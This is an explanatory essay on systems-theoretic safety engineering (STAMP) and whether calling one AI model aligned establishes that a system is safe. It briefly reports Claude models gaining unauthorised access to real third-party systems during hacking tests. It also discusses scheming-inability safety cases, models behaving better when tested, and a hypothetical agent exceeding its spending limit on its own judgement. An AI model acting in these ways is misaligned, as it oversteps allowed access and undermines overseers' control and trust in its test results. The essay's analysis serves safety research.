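# Systems-theoretic safety engineering as a challenge to component-level alignment

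## How safety engineers came to see accidents as failures of control

Systems-theoretic safety engineering treats accident prevention as a problem of controlling a whole system, including its machines, software, operators, managers and regulators. Its central theory is an accident model called STAMP, which Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, published in 2004 and expanded into a book in 2012. Engineers have since applied methods based on STAMP to aircraft, cars, chemical plants and hospitals. The approach has also reached artificial intelligence, where developers commonly train and test one model at a time and then judge whether that model is aligned, meaning that its behaviour or aims match what they intend. Writers in Leveson's tradition doubt that judging one part can settle whether a system is safe. Their doubt comes from an older disagreement about what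 causes accidents.

### Accidents as chains of events

The older model explains an accident as a chain of events, each directly causing the next, that usually starts with a broken part or a person's mistake. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson gives the example of a pressurised metal tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts at its operating pressure, and flying fragments injure someone nearby. Breaking the chain at any point prevents the injury, so engineers can coat the metal, thicken the wall, fit a diaphragm that gives way before the tank does, lower the pressure as the tank ages, or put up mesh screens to catch the fragments.

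The picture also lets engineers calculate the probability of an accident by multiplying the probabilities along the chain, provided they know how often each part fails and the failures are independent. If two relief valves each stick once in a thousand demands, both will stick about once in a million, which is the reason to fit a second one. Fault tree analysis, which works backward from a loss to the combinations of failures that could produce it, rests on this reasoning. So does failure modes and effects analysis, which works forward from each part. Leveson notes in the slides of *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* that such tools are now 50 to 75 years old.

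They worked well because mechanical and electromechanical systems came close to meeting their assumptions. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook of hazard analysis, list these assumptions: the components operate independently, they behave the same on the test bench as in the assembled system, no feedback loops or indirect interactions link them, and engineers can study their interactions two components at a time. Metal parts also wear out with some statistical regularity, so engineers can assign them meaningful failure rates. The designs were simple enough for engineers to think through or test most of the ways one part might disturb another.

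Even so, the facts of an accident don't determine where its chain of events begins or how those events are connected. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. A pilot had asked for clearance to fly the Rozo approach, and later typed the letter R into the flight management computer. In the computer's database R stood for a different radio beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Nobody disputes either event, but Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), lists seven ways to connect them, ranging from the pilot's haste to a mismatch between the printed chart and the database to the lack of any worldwide standard for such databases. Each is a complete explanation of the sequence. An investigator who stops at the pilot's haste will direct the recommendations at pilots.

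### What software changed

A computer program does not corrode or fatigue. Leveson describes software as the design of a machine without the physical machine, and asks what it could mean for a design to fail the way a pump does. If a program's instructions are wrong for some situation, it will carry them out every time that situation arises, and so will an identical backup copy. Writing a second, different version may not help much either. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control system, every software problem came from the extra code that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

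Software also removed physical limits on how complex a design could become. A designer of gears and levers soon runs into limits of space, weight and strength, but a programmer can keep adding functions until no one can work out how the program will behave under all conditions. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility.

The result is a kind of accident that the chain of failures describes badly. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz reported an example in 1982 from a batch reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water into the condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave everything it controlled as it was. One day a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, and the computer sounded the alarm and froze its settings, as specified. But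 the catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

No part had failed. The sensor and the computer met their specifications, and the relief valve opened under pressure as it should. More reliable versions of these parts would not have prevented the release. The plant had no rule that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst flows into the reactor, and nobody had told the programmers that the order in which the water and catalyst valves opened mattered.

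NASA lost a spacecraft in a similar way. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the leg sensors produced a brief false signal, which was normal for them. The software treated that signal as touchdown, in line with what its engineers had been told, and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. *Engineering a Safer World* classes both cases as component interaction accidents rather than component failure accidents. The cases prove that such accidents happen, but not what share of all accidents they make up, and component failures still cause accidents too.

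### Losses, hazards and reliability

To discuss accidents in which nothing breaks, engineers need terms that do not assume a breakage. The first is *loss*, an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. An *accident* is an event that produces a loss. Death and injury are losses, but so are a ruined mission, leaked data or a stalled transport service. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device therefore disabled the cars whenever they travelled on the region's ferries. They could not drive off at the other end, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

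A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and on where people live. The plant's engineers can't control those conditions, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to enter. Two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation is a hazard, but simply being in the air is not, even though it exposes an aircraft to danger, because aircraft have to fly. Engineers turn each hazard into a *safety constraint*, a limit on the system's behaviour that keeps it out of the hazardous state. In this example, the constraint is that aircraft must keep at least the minimum separation.

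*Reliability* is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of losses. A system can have either one without the other. A chemical plant that meets its daily quota without interruption while poisoning the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. Old railway signals had a weighted arm that dropped to the stop position if the control cable snapped, so a signal with a poor cable was unreliable but still safe. Leveson (2026) argues in *Safety-III* that safety depends on context and reliability does not. Her example is a gun that works equally well in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall. Firing it is safe in the desert, if the shooter points it away from themselves, but not in the mall.

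The two aims can conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and so may do more damage.

### The control loop

If accidents can start without a failure, prevention has to target something other than failures. Leveson draws on control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a process within limits. In a home with a thermostat, the *controlled process* is the air in a room, and the *controller* is the thermostat, whose goal is to keep the temperature within a range. The controller contains a *process model*. In a person, this would be a set of beliefs about the state of the process, while in a simple thermostat it is little more than the current temperature. The thermostat compares that temperature with the range and issues a *control action*, such as turning on the heating. As the air warms, a sensor measures its temperature and sends the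 measurement back as *feedback*, which updates the process model. The loop then repeats.

Suppose someone puts a lamp beside the sensor. The sensor correctly measures the warm air around it, the thermostat correctly leaves the heating off, and the pipes at the far end of the room freeze. This happens because the process model no longer matches the process. Leveson holds that accidents involving software or human decisions usually happen this way. The resulting control action may be missing, wrong, mistimed, stopped too soon, or applied too long. If it leads to a hazard, she calls it an *unsafe control action*.

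In a landing accident in Warsaw, two controllers, an Airbus A320's pilots and its software, had conflicting process models. The software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, whenever the aircraft was in the air. It detected a landing from signs such as the weight on the wheels and how fast they spun. On a very wet runway the wheels skimmed over the water, and the software's process model stayed at "not landed". The pilots knew they were on the ground and commanded reverse thrust. The software blocked the command, as designed for an aircraft in flight, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

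Control loops also form a hierarchy. An autopilot sends commands to the control surfaces on the wings and tail and receives their positions in return. The flight crew switches the autopilot on and off, sets its targets and reads its status, so the autopilot is the controller in one loop and the controlled process in the next. Airline managers give crews procedures and receive their reports. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration, which issues rules and certificates and collects incident data, while Congress passes laws and holds hearings. A parallel hierarchy governs aircraft development, from legislators down through the manufacturer's management to its designers. The two hierarchies need to communicate because an airline has to know what operating conditions the manufacturer assumed, and the manufacturer has to learn how the aircraft performs in service.

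This whole arrangement is called the *control structure*. Constraints pass down it and feedback passes up, sometimes slowly. A new standard, for example, can take years. "Control" is meant broadly, so a physical interlock, a maintenance schedule, an insurance policy and a company's system of rewards can all serve as controls. An arrow drawn from one level to the next shows only that a channel exists, not that those below will obey.

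In STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), losses occur when the control structure does not enforce the constraints that keep a system out of hazards. The disturbance may come from a broken part, from outside the system, or from an interaction among parts that all work. Investigators should therefore ask why the controls were inadequate, and engineers should design controls that will enforce the constraints.

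STAMP still covers accidents caused by chains of failures, but treats them as one kind among others. Engineers use two methods based on the model, STPA to look for hazards in advance and CAST to investigate accidents afterwards. Other schools also look beyond individual components, including normal accident theory and resilience engineering. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises normal accident theory, and Leveson rejects the best-known recent programme in resilience engineering.

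### The AI model as the unit of judgement

In artificial intelligence, the component of most interest is the model, the trained program that produces answers and increasingly takes actions through other software. In *component-level alignment*, a developer trains a single model to behave as intended, tests it on its own, and reports a verdict on it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes verdicts of this kind. In June 2026 it reported that an automated assessment had found that Claude Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, a category that included deception and cooperation with a user's misuse. Anthropic also released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with different safeguards and for different users. Because the assessment was of the underlying model, Anthropic inferred that Fable 5's level of alignment would be similar despite these differences.

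Developers distinguish "aligned" from "safe". Anthropic wrote that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was its best-aligned release by a significant margin and also that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's test report, explains that both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly, even if it does so less often. Developers also base their case for safety partly on measures around the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and, separately, that measures such as monitoring and sandboxing would limit the harm if it existed.

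Both kinds of analysis can be applied to a recent set of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August, after a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

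An engineer using STAMP would start with the false process model that the test's designers had supplied, the missing barrier to the internet, and the months without feedback. Anthropic's assessment, as its title indicates, examines the alignment of the models. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which brought Leveson's lessons to AI, starts from the premise that no design choice about the model alone can make an AI system safe. A developer might reply that a model, unlike a relief valve, carries its dispositions into every system that uses it, so a judgement about the model bears on all of them. If losses can occur while every component behaves as its designers intended, how much does calling an AI model aligned establish about the safety of the system that contains it?

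## The claim that safety is a property of the whole system, and the reductionist replies

Safety engineers hold that safety is a property of the system and not of its components. Writers on AI have adopted this view, but they use it to make claims of very different strength. The weakest is the *context claim*, that a part's safety depends on its context, so the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. The *composition claim* is that parts which are each safe by their makers' standards can still form an unsafe whole. The *irreducibility claim* is far stronger than either of these. It is that nobody can analyse the safety of a whole into properties of its parts, however well they choose the properties.

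The difference matters to a developer who trains and tests one model at a time. If the context claim is true, the developer only has to state the context. If the composition claim is true, someone must also check how the parts fit together. If the irreducibility claim is true, no finding about a model could serve as a step in an argument that a system is safe.

### Safety in a context

Leveson illustrates the claim that safety depends on context with a gun that is equally reliable in the desert and the shopping mall but not equally safe. A footnote in *Engineering a Safer World* adds that reliability also varies slightly with the environment, since heat or magnetic interference can affect a part. But engineers can still measure a part's basic reliability in isolation, whereas its safety is undefined until someone specifies an environment.

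In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply this claim to the misuse of language models. A phishing email may tell its reader that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never receives it, so a developer who wants to stop a model from writing phishing emails would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary laboratory questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

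Their essay is about misuse, and they expect the argument to apply less strongly to accidents, bias and hidden instructions that an attacker plants in a model's input. They also grant exceptions, such as sexual abuse material involving children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they do not call aligning models useless. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture agreed. A model that lacks this context can still follow a useful but blunt rule. Many developers have their models refuse all nudity, because users lose little when some harmless requests for it are refused, whereas they would lose a great deal if models refused to write any emails.

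The argument also depends on the model seeing little. An AI agent with access to a mailbox and a browser may well see the attachment and the web page behind the link. The extra context helps prevent accidents more than deliberate misuse, because an attacker who runs the model decides what to show it.

In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover (2026), an engineer writing after a STAMP workshop at MIT, argues that systems can be safe or unsafe but "components cannot". On this view, asking whether a model is safe is a category error, because safety is not a property a model can have. Snover gives the example of a hard disk. A system that stores a hospital's only copy of its patient records on one disk is unsafe, but the same disk may be fine if it holds one of many copies spread over three data centres. Similarly, a program that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog" is safe however clever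 the model inside it is. A system that uses the same model to give diagnoses in a rural emergency room, with no doctor to check them, may not be.

The examples support the context claim, but the charge of a category error would apply to nearly every system as well as to components. *AI Safety* (2026), which sets out an architecture for assuring AI systems, notes that a model together with its guardrails can become a component of a larger system. A hospital's record system is likewise a component of the hospital. If no component could be safe, then neither could any system that forms part of a larger one. Leveson's footnote avoids this problem because it allows a component to be safe relative to a specified environment. Regulators make no category error when they license medicines as safe for a stated use at a stated dose. Similarly, a developer could meaningfully claim that a model is safe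 in any product that gives it certain permissions and no others, though the claim might be false or too hard to prove.

O'Keefe, a writer on AI and law, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with a post called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. The post is mostly about where to intervene, although its title suggests a direct contradiction. It argues that the best place to reduce a risk is sometimes the model and sometimes the surrounding system or the setting of use, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of this. One can also accept all of it and still think that safety belongs to the system, just as an engineer can make a plant safer by thickening a tank wall without supposing that the plant's safety is a property of the wall. O'Keefe's reply is a good answer to anyone who infers from the context claim that work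 on models is wasted.

The claim that safety depends on context now has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts interactions with users, tools and the rest of the world as part of AI safety, but it reports that system-level and organisation-level safety audits are still uncommon.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

The composition claim draws on the engineers' distinction between safety and reliability. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts that defines an AI system's safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. In Dobbe's view, technical methods that make a model's outputs more dependable improve its reliability. Following Leveson, Dobbe argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

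The example against sufficiency is facial recognition, which has become increasingly accurate. A system that works perfectly will help a government or company that wants to marginalise a group. The example against necessity is weather forecasting in aviation. An AI model's forecast is sometimes wrong, and the mistake may cost money, but flights remain safe because real-time measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

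The argument against necessity shows that no particular part has to be highly reliable, but something in the system still has to enforce the safety constraint dependably. The forecast can be unreliable because the measurements and the pilots compensate for its errors. The designers also need to know roughly how often the forecast goes wrong, and in what way, or they can't judge how much the pilots have to make up for. Snover asks AI researchers for the same kind of knowledge about models: error rates, thresholds and failure patterns that engineers can reproduce. AI models lack the data sheets that come with hard disks. Snover calls turning vague worries about models into such measurements the most important unsolved problem in the area, so the essay gives component testing a large role even though it denies that components can be safe.

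In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explicitly extend the argument to alignment. (AUC is a common measure of how well a classifier performs.) They treat a model's scores on tests of alignment, bias or robustness as properties of a component. In their view, developers can test for these properties and responsible design requires them, but they do not establish safety. One lesson they draw from past disasters is that safe components do not imply safe systems, and their main example is Chernobyl. They say investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure. Chernobyl is an awkward example, since they also mention poorly recorded changes to the control rods and engineers who ran the reactor in ways its designers had not intended. The Mars Polar Lander, whose legs and software both met their specifications, is a clearer example.

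In a simpler, hypothetical example, a company gives two AI purchasing agents a shared budget of 100 and allows each to spend up to 60. The system's safety constraint is that their combined spending must not exceed 100. If each agent makes a sensible purchase for 60, both comply with their own limits, but the company spends 120. Testing either agent alone would not reveal a violation, because the broken constraint applies to the sum of what they spend.

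A reductionist can fix this by limiting each agent to 50. The total then cannot exceed 50 + 50 = 100, and the auditor can confirm this by checking the agents one at a time. The auditor has then proved a safety property of the whole from properties of the parts, so the irreducibility claim cannot be true of every system.

However, someone had to calculate the limit of 50 by dividing the company's total budget by the number of agents, so it is not a fact about either agent. The proof also rests on assumptions about the agents' surroundings: that there are only two agents, that the budget stays at 100, that nobody else draws on the account, and that each limit covers everything an agent spends, not just a single purchase. If another department adds a third agent with a limit of 50, spending can reach 150 while all three comply. Testing the first two agents again would give the same result as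 before, because they have not changed.

The repair also forbids some safe combinations. If one agent needs 60 and the other only 20, the total of 80 is within budget, but the new limits don't allow it. On a graph of *a* against *b*, the safe combinations fill a triangle with an area of 5,000, and the combinations that the limits allow fill a square with an area of 2,500. Unequal limits allow less, since limits of *s* and 100 − *s* give a rectangle with an area of *s*(100 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is 50. Fixed, separate limits therefore rule out at least half of the safe combinations. The developers who have their models refuse all nudity accept a similar loss, because a part that has no information about the rest of the system can enforce the system's constraint only by giving up some harmless behaviour.

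The company could recover the lost half with a shared ledger that approves a purchase only if the running total stays within 100. In control theory terms, this places a controller above the two agents and gives it feedback. But if the ledger checks both requests against the same balance of 100 before it records either purchase, it will approve both, and the total will again be 120.

### Proving a property of the whole from its parts

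The 50-each repair is a small instance of a general engineering method called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each part has a contract, which consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour as long as that assumption holds. To prove that the whole system has a property, an engineer shows that each part's assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees or from known facts about the environment, and then that the guarantees together imply the property. The argument could become circular where two parts rely on each other. One way to avoid this is to show that both guarantees hold at the start and that neither part can be the first to break its own.

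This method suits the English batch reactor, which lacked the constraint that catalyst may flow only while cooling water flows. A contract for the cooling unit could guarantee that it sends a "ready" signal only while the water is running at the full rate, assuming that its flow meter is accurate. A contract for the catalyst valve could guarantee that the valve is open only while that signal arrives, assuming that no other device can send it. If both contracts hold, the constraint holds. They would also have to hold during an alarm, when the real computer froze its settings. The method would have prevented the release, but only if somebody had first realised that the relation between water and catalyst mattered.

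In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby (2011) traces most failures in systems of this kind to unintended or incorrect interactions among components. Unintended interactions call for partitioning, for example by giving each program its own memory so that it can't overwrite another's. Verification is needed for the intended ones, and it depends on its assumptions being correct. To find those assumptions, Rushby uses a program to explore the possible behaviour of a very simplified design, and a human works out from the results what each component must assume.

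None of this is reductionism as the systems school usually describes it. DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from a company that certifies ships and industrial plants, describes the reductionist as someone who blames unsafe behaviour on the failure of individual components and overlooks their interactions. That description fits an engineer who only counts failures, but not one who writes contracts, because a contract states what a component needs from its neighbours and what it gives them.

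Contracts also have limits. Rushby's slides *Composition of Critical Properties* require that a system have no unintended interactions, but note that in most systems almost every component can affect every other one indirectly. A proof also covers only the properties that someone thought to state. Engineers can prove that water always flows with the catalyst, and something else can still destroy the plant. Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* treats this as a problem of ignorance, which designers can try to reduce. The slides relay a proposal that designers record how ignorant they are about each requirement, so that they can replace a poorly understood component with a simpler one. Designers can also build systems that adapt to whatever they have missed.

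*System safety as an emergent property in composite systems* (2009) takes a middle position. It calls decomposition problematic for safety but identifies special cases in which engineers can partly break a system's safety goal down into subsystem goals. The work included a trial that monitored the goals of a semi-autonomous car system and its subsystems while the system ran. Monitoring both levels is a sensible precaution because, if every subsystem meets its goal and the system does not, some assumption in the decomposition was wrong.

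For AI models, a contract is harder to write and keep. The same input can produce different outputs, so the guarantee will usually be statistical. The contract may also remain in place after the model it describes has been replaced. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a supplier may update a model outside the control of the company whose product contains it, so the company can no longer treat the tested configuration as fixed.

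Even a claim that seems to be about the model alone can contain an assumption about its surroundings. Google DeepMind made a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that one of its models was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. It argued that a model cannot scheme if it lacks stealth and awareness of its situation, and that tests can show whether it lacks them. Such an inability, if real, would be valuable in every system that used the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) finds the approach understandable but objects that in realistic use inside a company the relevant system "is not just the base model". The reviewers wanted to know where knowledge about the deployment resides, where goals come from and where planning happens, and any of these may lie partly outside the model. They did not receive an adequate description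 of the system, so they built their own. In the language of contracts, the safety case assumed that nothing around the model would supply what the model lacked.

### Weak and strong emergence

If contracts can work at all, it is odd that safety engineers call safety irreducible. The word can refer to either of two ideas, which philosophers call weak and strong emergence. A property is *weakly emergent* if no part has it alone but it follows from the parts, their arrangement and their interactions, even if that is hard to work out. A property is *strongly emergent* if it would not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts and all their interactions, as some philosophers think is true of consciousness. The engineers' claim would be true if safety were strongly emergent.

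Leveson's language can sound that way. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, emergent properties do not exist at lower levels and are irreducible. But its example is the shape of an apple, which it calls "eventually explainable" in terms of the apple's cells. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), a post on a philosophy of social science blog, notes this tension and concludes that Leveson does not use "irreducible" in its usual philosophical sense. The components lack the property, but their composition and interactions explain it. Kroll and colleagues define an emergent property as one that is easy to state for the whole system but needlessly complicated to state part by part. Both accounts describe weak emergence.

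The overspent budget is about as weakly emergent as a property can be, since neither agent overspent and the total is just 60 + 60. DNV's *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* denies that components possess "the property 'safety'". Even if that is right, it may still be possible to derive the system's safety from facts about its components. Neither purchasing agent has a joint total below 100 as a property of its own, but a limit on each agent ensures that the total stays below 100.

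The critics of component-level alignment do not need the irreducibility claim. Narayanan and Kapoor need the context claim only for most kinds of misuse, while Snover needs it for every component. Kroll and colleagues and Dobbe need the composition claim as well, but Dobbe also says that designers should state the safety requirements of the system in its context of use and then translate them into requirements on the components and their interactions. Leveson's account of systems engineering includes the same step, in which engineers divide a system into subsystems and impose safety constraints on each. Designers and engineers would have no reason to do this if they thought that safety could not be analysed into properties of parts and their relations.

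Irreducibility remains only as a practical difficulty, though it may be a severe one. Leveson places modern engineered systems in a class that systems theorists call *organised complexity*. A gas has far too many molecules for anyone to follow, but averages describe it well. A planetary system has few enough bodies for astronomers to study their interactions in pairs. But large software systems and organisations are too intricate for complete analysis and too structured for averages. The safety of such a system may follow from facts about its parts in a way that no one can trace. How often this happens depends on the system and on the tools engineers have, so a definition of emergence cannot settle it.

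### Whether alignment is a kind of reliability

The critics mostly assume that "aligned" describes how reliably a model behaves. Dobbe grants that training a model on human feedback may make it more reliable, but denies that this can support a claim of safety. Kroll and colleagues class alignment among efforts to raise the performance required of a component. Some writing on alignment gives grounds for this assumption. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), for example, describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity.

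Still, reliability is judged against a specification, and alignment against people's intentions. The Mars Polar Lander's software was reliable when it shut off the engines above the surface, but it was not doing what anyone wanted. The same difference applies to human operators. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring a prescribed procedure, and that at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, they contributed to one by following their instructions. In the book's terms, an operator who prevents an accident by departing from a bad procedure is unreliable but safe.

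A merely reliable purchasing agent will spend its 60, but one that is aligned with what the company wants might first ask whether the other agent has bought anything, or point out that the two limits of 60 add up to more than 100. An aligned part may notice and repair a gap in its own instructions, which a relief valve can't do, so the argument that reliability is insufficient for safety does not automatically carry over to alignment.

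But it needs information to do so. If neither agent can see the other's purchases, or neither knows that the other exists, the total will still reach 120 even if both want the company to stay within its budget, because their process models are wrong. So alignment is insufficient too, but for a different reason from the one Dobbe gives for reliability, and the remedy is also different. The company would do better to connect the agents to a common record than to train them to care more about budgets. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents use such information well.

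Good judgement in one part can also undermine a proof about the whole. Suppose that each agent has a limit of 50 and that one of them spends 55, because the purchase is a bargain and it believes the company would approve. The agent may be right about that, but the proof depends on its keeping to 50, and if the other agent spends its full share, the total is 105. Leveson observes that whether human operators are praised or punished for a deviation tends to depend on how it turned out. The designer of a system with AI agents has to decide beforehand how much to rely on the agents' judgement and how much on their keeping to their limits, and a test that rewards one may penalise the other.

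The evidence of reliability also differs between valves and models. Engineers estimate a valve's failure rate by observing many valves under known conditions, and a valve does not behave better because someone is testing it. A model with aims of its own might behave better during tests, and if it did, its test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Kroll and colleagues allow that conformance to human values, like bias or robustness, can have one measure for a component and another for the whole system. For the purchasing agents, the component-level measure is whether each agent tries to do what the company wants, given what it can see. The system-level measure is whether the company's purchasing, with its agents, limits and ledger, does what the company wants. Two well-meaning agents that cannot see each other's purchases would pass the first test and fail the second.

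## Where normal accident theory, STAMP and resilience engineering disagree

A shared ledger can stop two purchasing agents from overspending if a designer anticipates the problem. Safety researchers disagree about how much designers can anticipate. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who founded normal accident theory, thought that foresight must eventually fail in some systems, and that society should do without the most dangerous of them. Leveson thinks good design can control much more than Perrow believed. Resilience engineering researchers expect every design to have gaps and rely on people to fill them.

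### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow built normal accident theory on the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A small fault in the plant's water-cleaning equipment interrupted the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. The backup water supply did not help at first, because someone had left two of its valves closed after a routine test.

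At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the light showed only the signal the valve had received, not its position. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam. Their other readings conflicted, with pressure falling in the core but rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the whole system. They had no gauge for the water level in the core. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill up, so they cut back the emergency pumps sending water to the core, and more than half of the core melted.

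Perrow sorted systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't quickly understand. An assembly line has little, because a fault in the middle affects the later stations in an obvious order. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one has more. *Tight coupling* means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others because there is little slack to stop it. In a tightly coupled system, the steps can't be delayed or reordered, and there is only one way to do the job.

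A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, gives a dam as an example of a tightly coupled system with simple interactions. When it fails, nothing holds back the water, but it is clear what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators may have to act before they can understand what is happening.

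Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable starts from the fact that no part, procedure or operator is perfect. Designers guard against the failures they foresee, mostly one at a time, but failures can also combine. The staff of Three Mile Island looked after one or two thousand valves, and a thousand valves make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can check them all. Perrow argued that sooner or later some small failures will combine in a way that defeats the safeguards, and tight coupling will spread the damage before anyone understands it, causing a *system accident*, or *normal accident*.

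"Normal" here means that the accident is inherent in the system, not that it is frequent. Suppose a reactor has one chance in a thousand of such an accident each year. Over 400 reactor-years, which Perrow expected American plants to accumulate in five calendar years, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent. Over 4,000 reactor-years it is about 98 per cent. Over enough years, any risk that stays above zero makes an accident inevitable, so inevitability alone is a poor reason to ban a technology. Perrow's proposal to abandon some systems also depended on how many people a single accident could kill.

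Perrow also thought that tight coupling and complexity make opposite demands on management. A tightly coupled system needs quick decisions from the top, where people can see the whole, while a complex one needs decisions from the operators closest to the equipment, who have the best chance of making sense of strange behaviour. He saw no way to meet both demands without an expensive redesign.

Three Mile Island is an imperfect example of an unforeseeable accident. In 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the pumps. Their reactor was running at only nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then wrote a memo recommending that other plants be warned, but it stalled inside the company until after the Three Mile Island accident. Perrow replies that such warnings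 stand out only in hindsight, since the regulator was receiving some 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety. Even the corrected instructions proved dangerous at another plant a few months later. Still, engineers had understood how the accident would unfold and the operators did not, so better communication between them might have prevented it.

### Organisations that rarely fail

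Perrow's pessimism provoked a reply from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others, who studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. These *high-reliability organisations* included American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. At least three people on a carrier share control over the gear that catches a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. The researchers attributed the good safety records to such overlapping responsibilities, a preoccupation with failure, and a readiness to learn from small problems.

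They also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma that management must be centralised and decentralised at the same time. As *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019) explains it, an organisation can follow a clear chain of command in ordinary work and switch to letting the people on the spot decide in a crisis. Leaders prepare for the switch by settling in advance the premises on which others will base their decisions, according to *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021).

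Leveson and colleagues reject the conclusions of both camps. Perrow had placed whole industries on a chart of complexity against coupling. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, and mining and most manufacturing lower down. But commercial aircraft rarely crash, no accident has set off a nuclear explosion, and mining has a long record of deaths.

One reason for the mismatch is that Perrow's chart leaves out hazard. A sweet factory may have processes as intricate as an oil refinery's, but it does not contain as much energy or toxic material. A second reason is that engineers choose how tightly to couple a design, so two plants in the same industry can belong in different places on the chart. Perrow put space missions in the dangerous corner, for complex and tightly coupled systems, although spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. He also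 admitted in a footnote that the chart might be circular, because his rough idea of how often a system had accidents might have influenced where he placed it.

Leveson and colleagues argue that the high-reliability researchers made a similar mistake when they cited air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that works. Its designers had deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct an error. The researchers had also picked organisations for their good records, which makes it hard to tell which habits produced those records. Giving a sailor on an aircraft carrier the authority to stop a landing works because an aircraft that flies on over open sea is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing can't see all the traffic and may meet another aircraft taking off from a crossing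 runway.

La Porte and a colleague described the organisations they studied as knowing almost everything technical about their work, but few dangerous systems can be understood that completely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, contrast these organisations with the Space Shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components critical to its survival and more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. They add that aircraft carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities.

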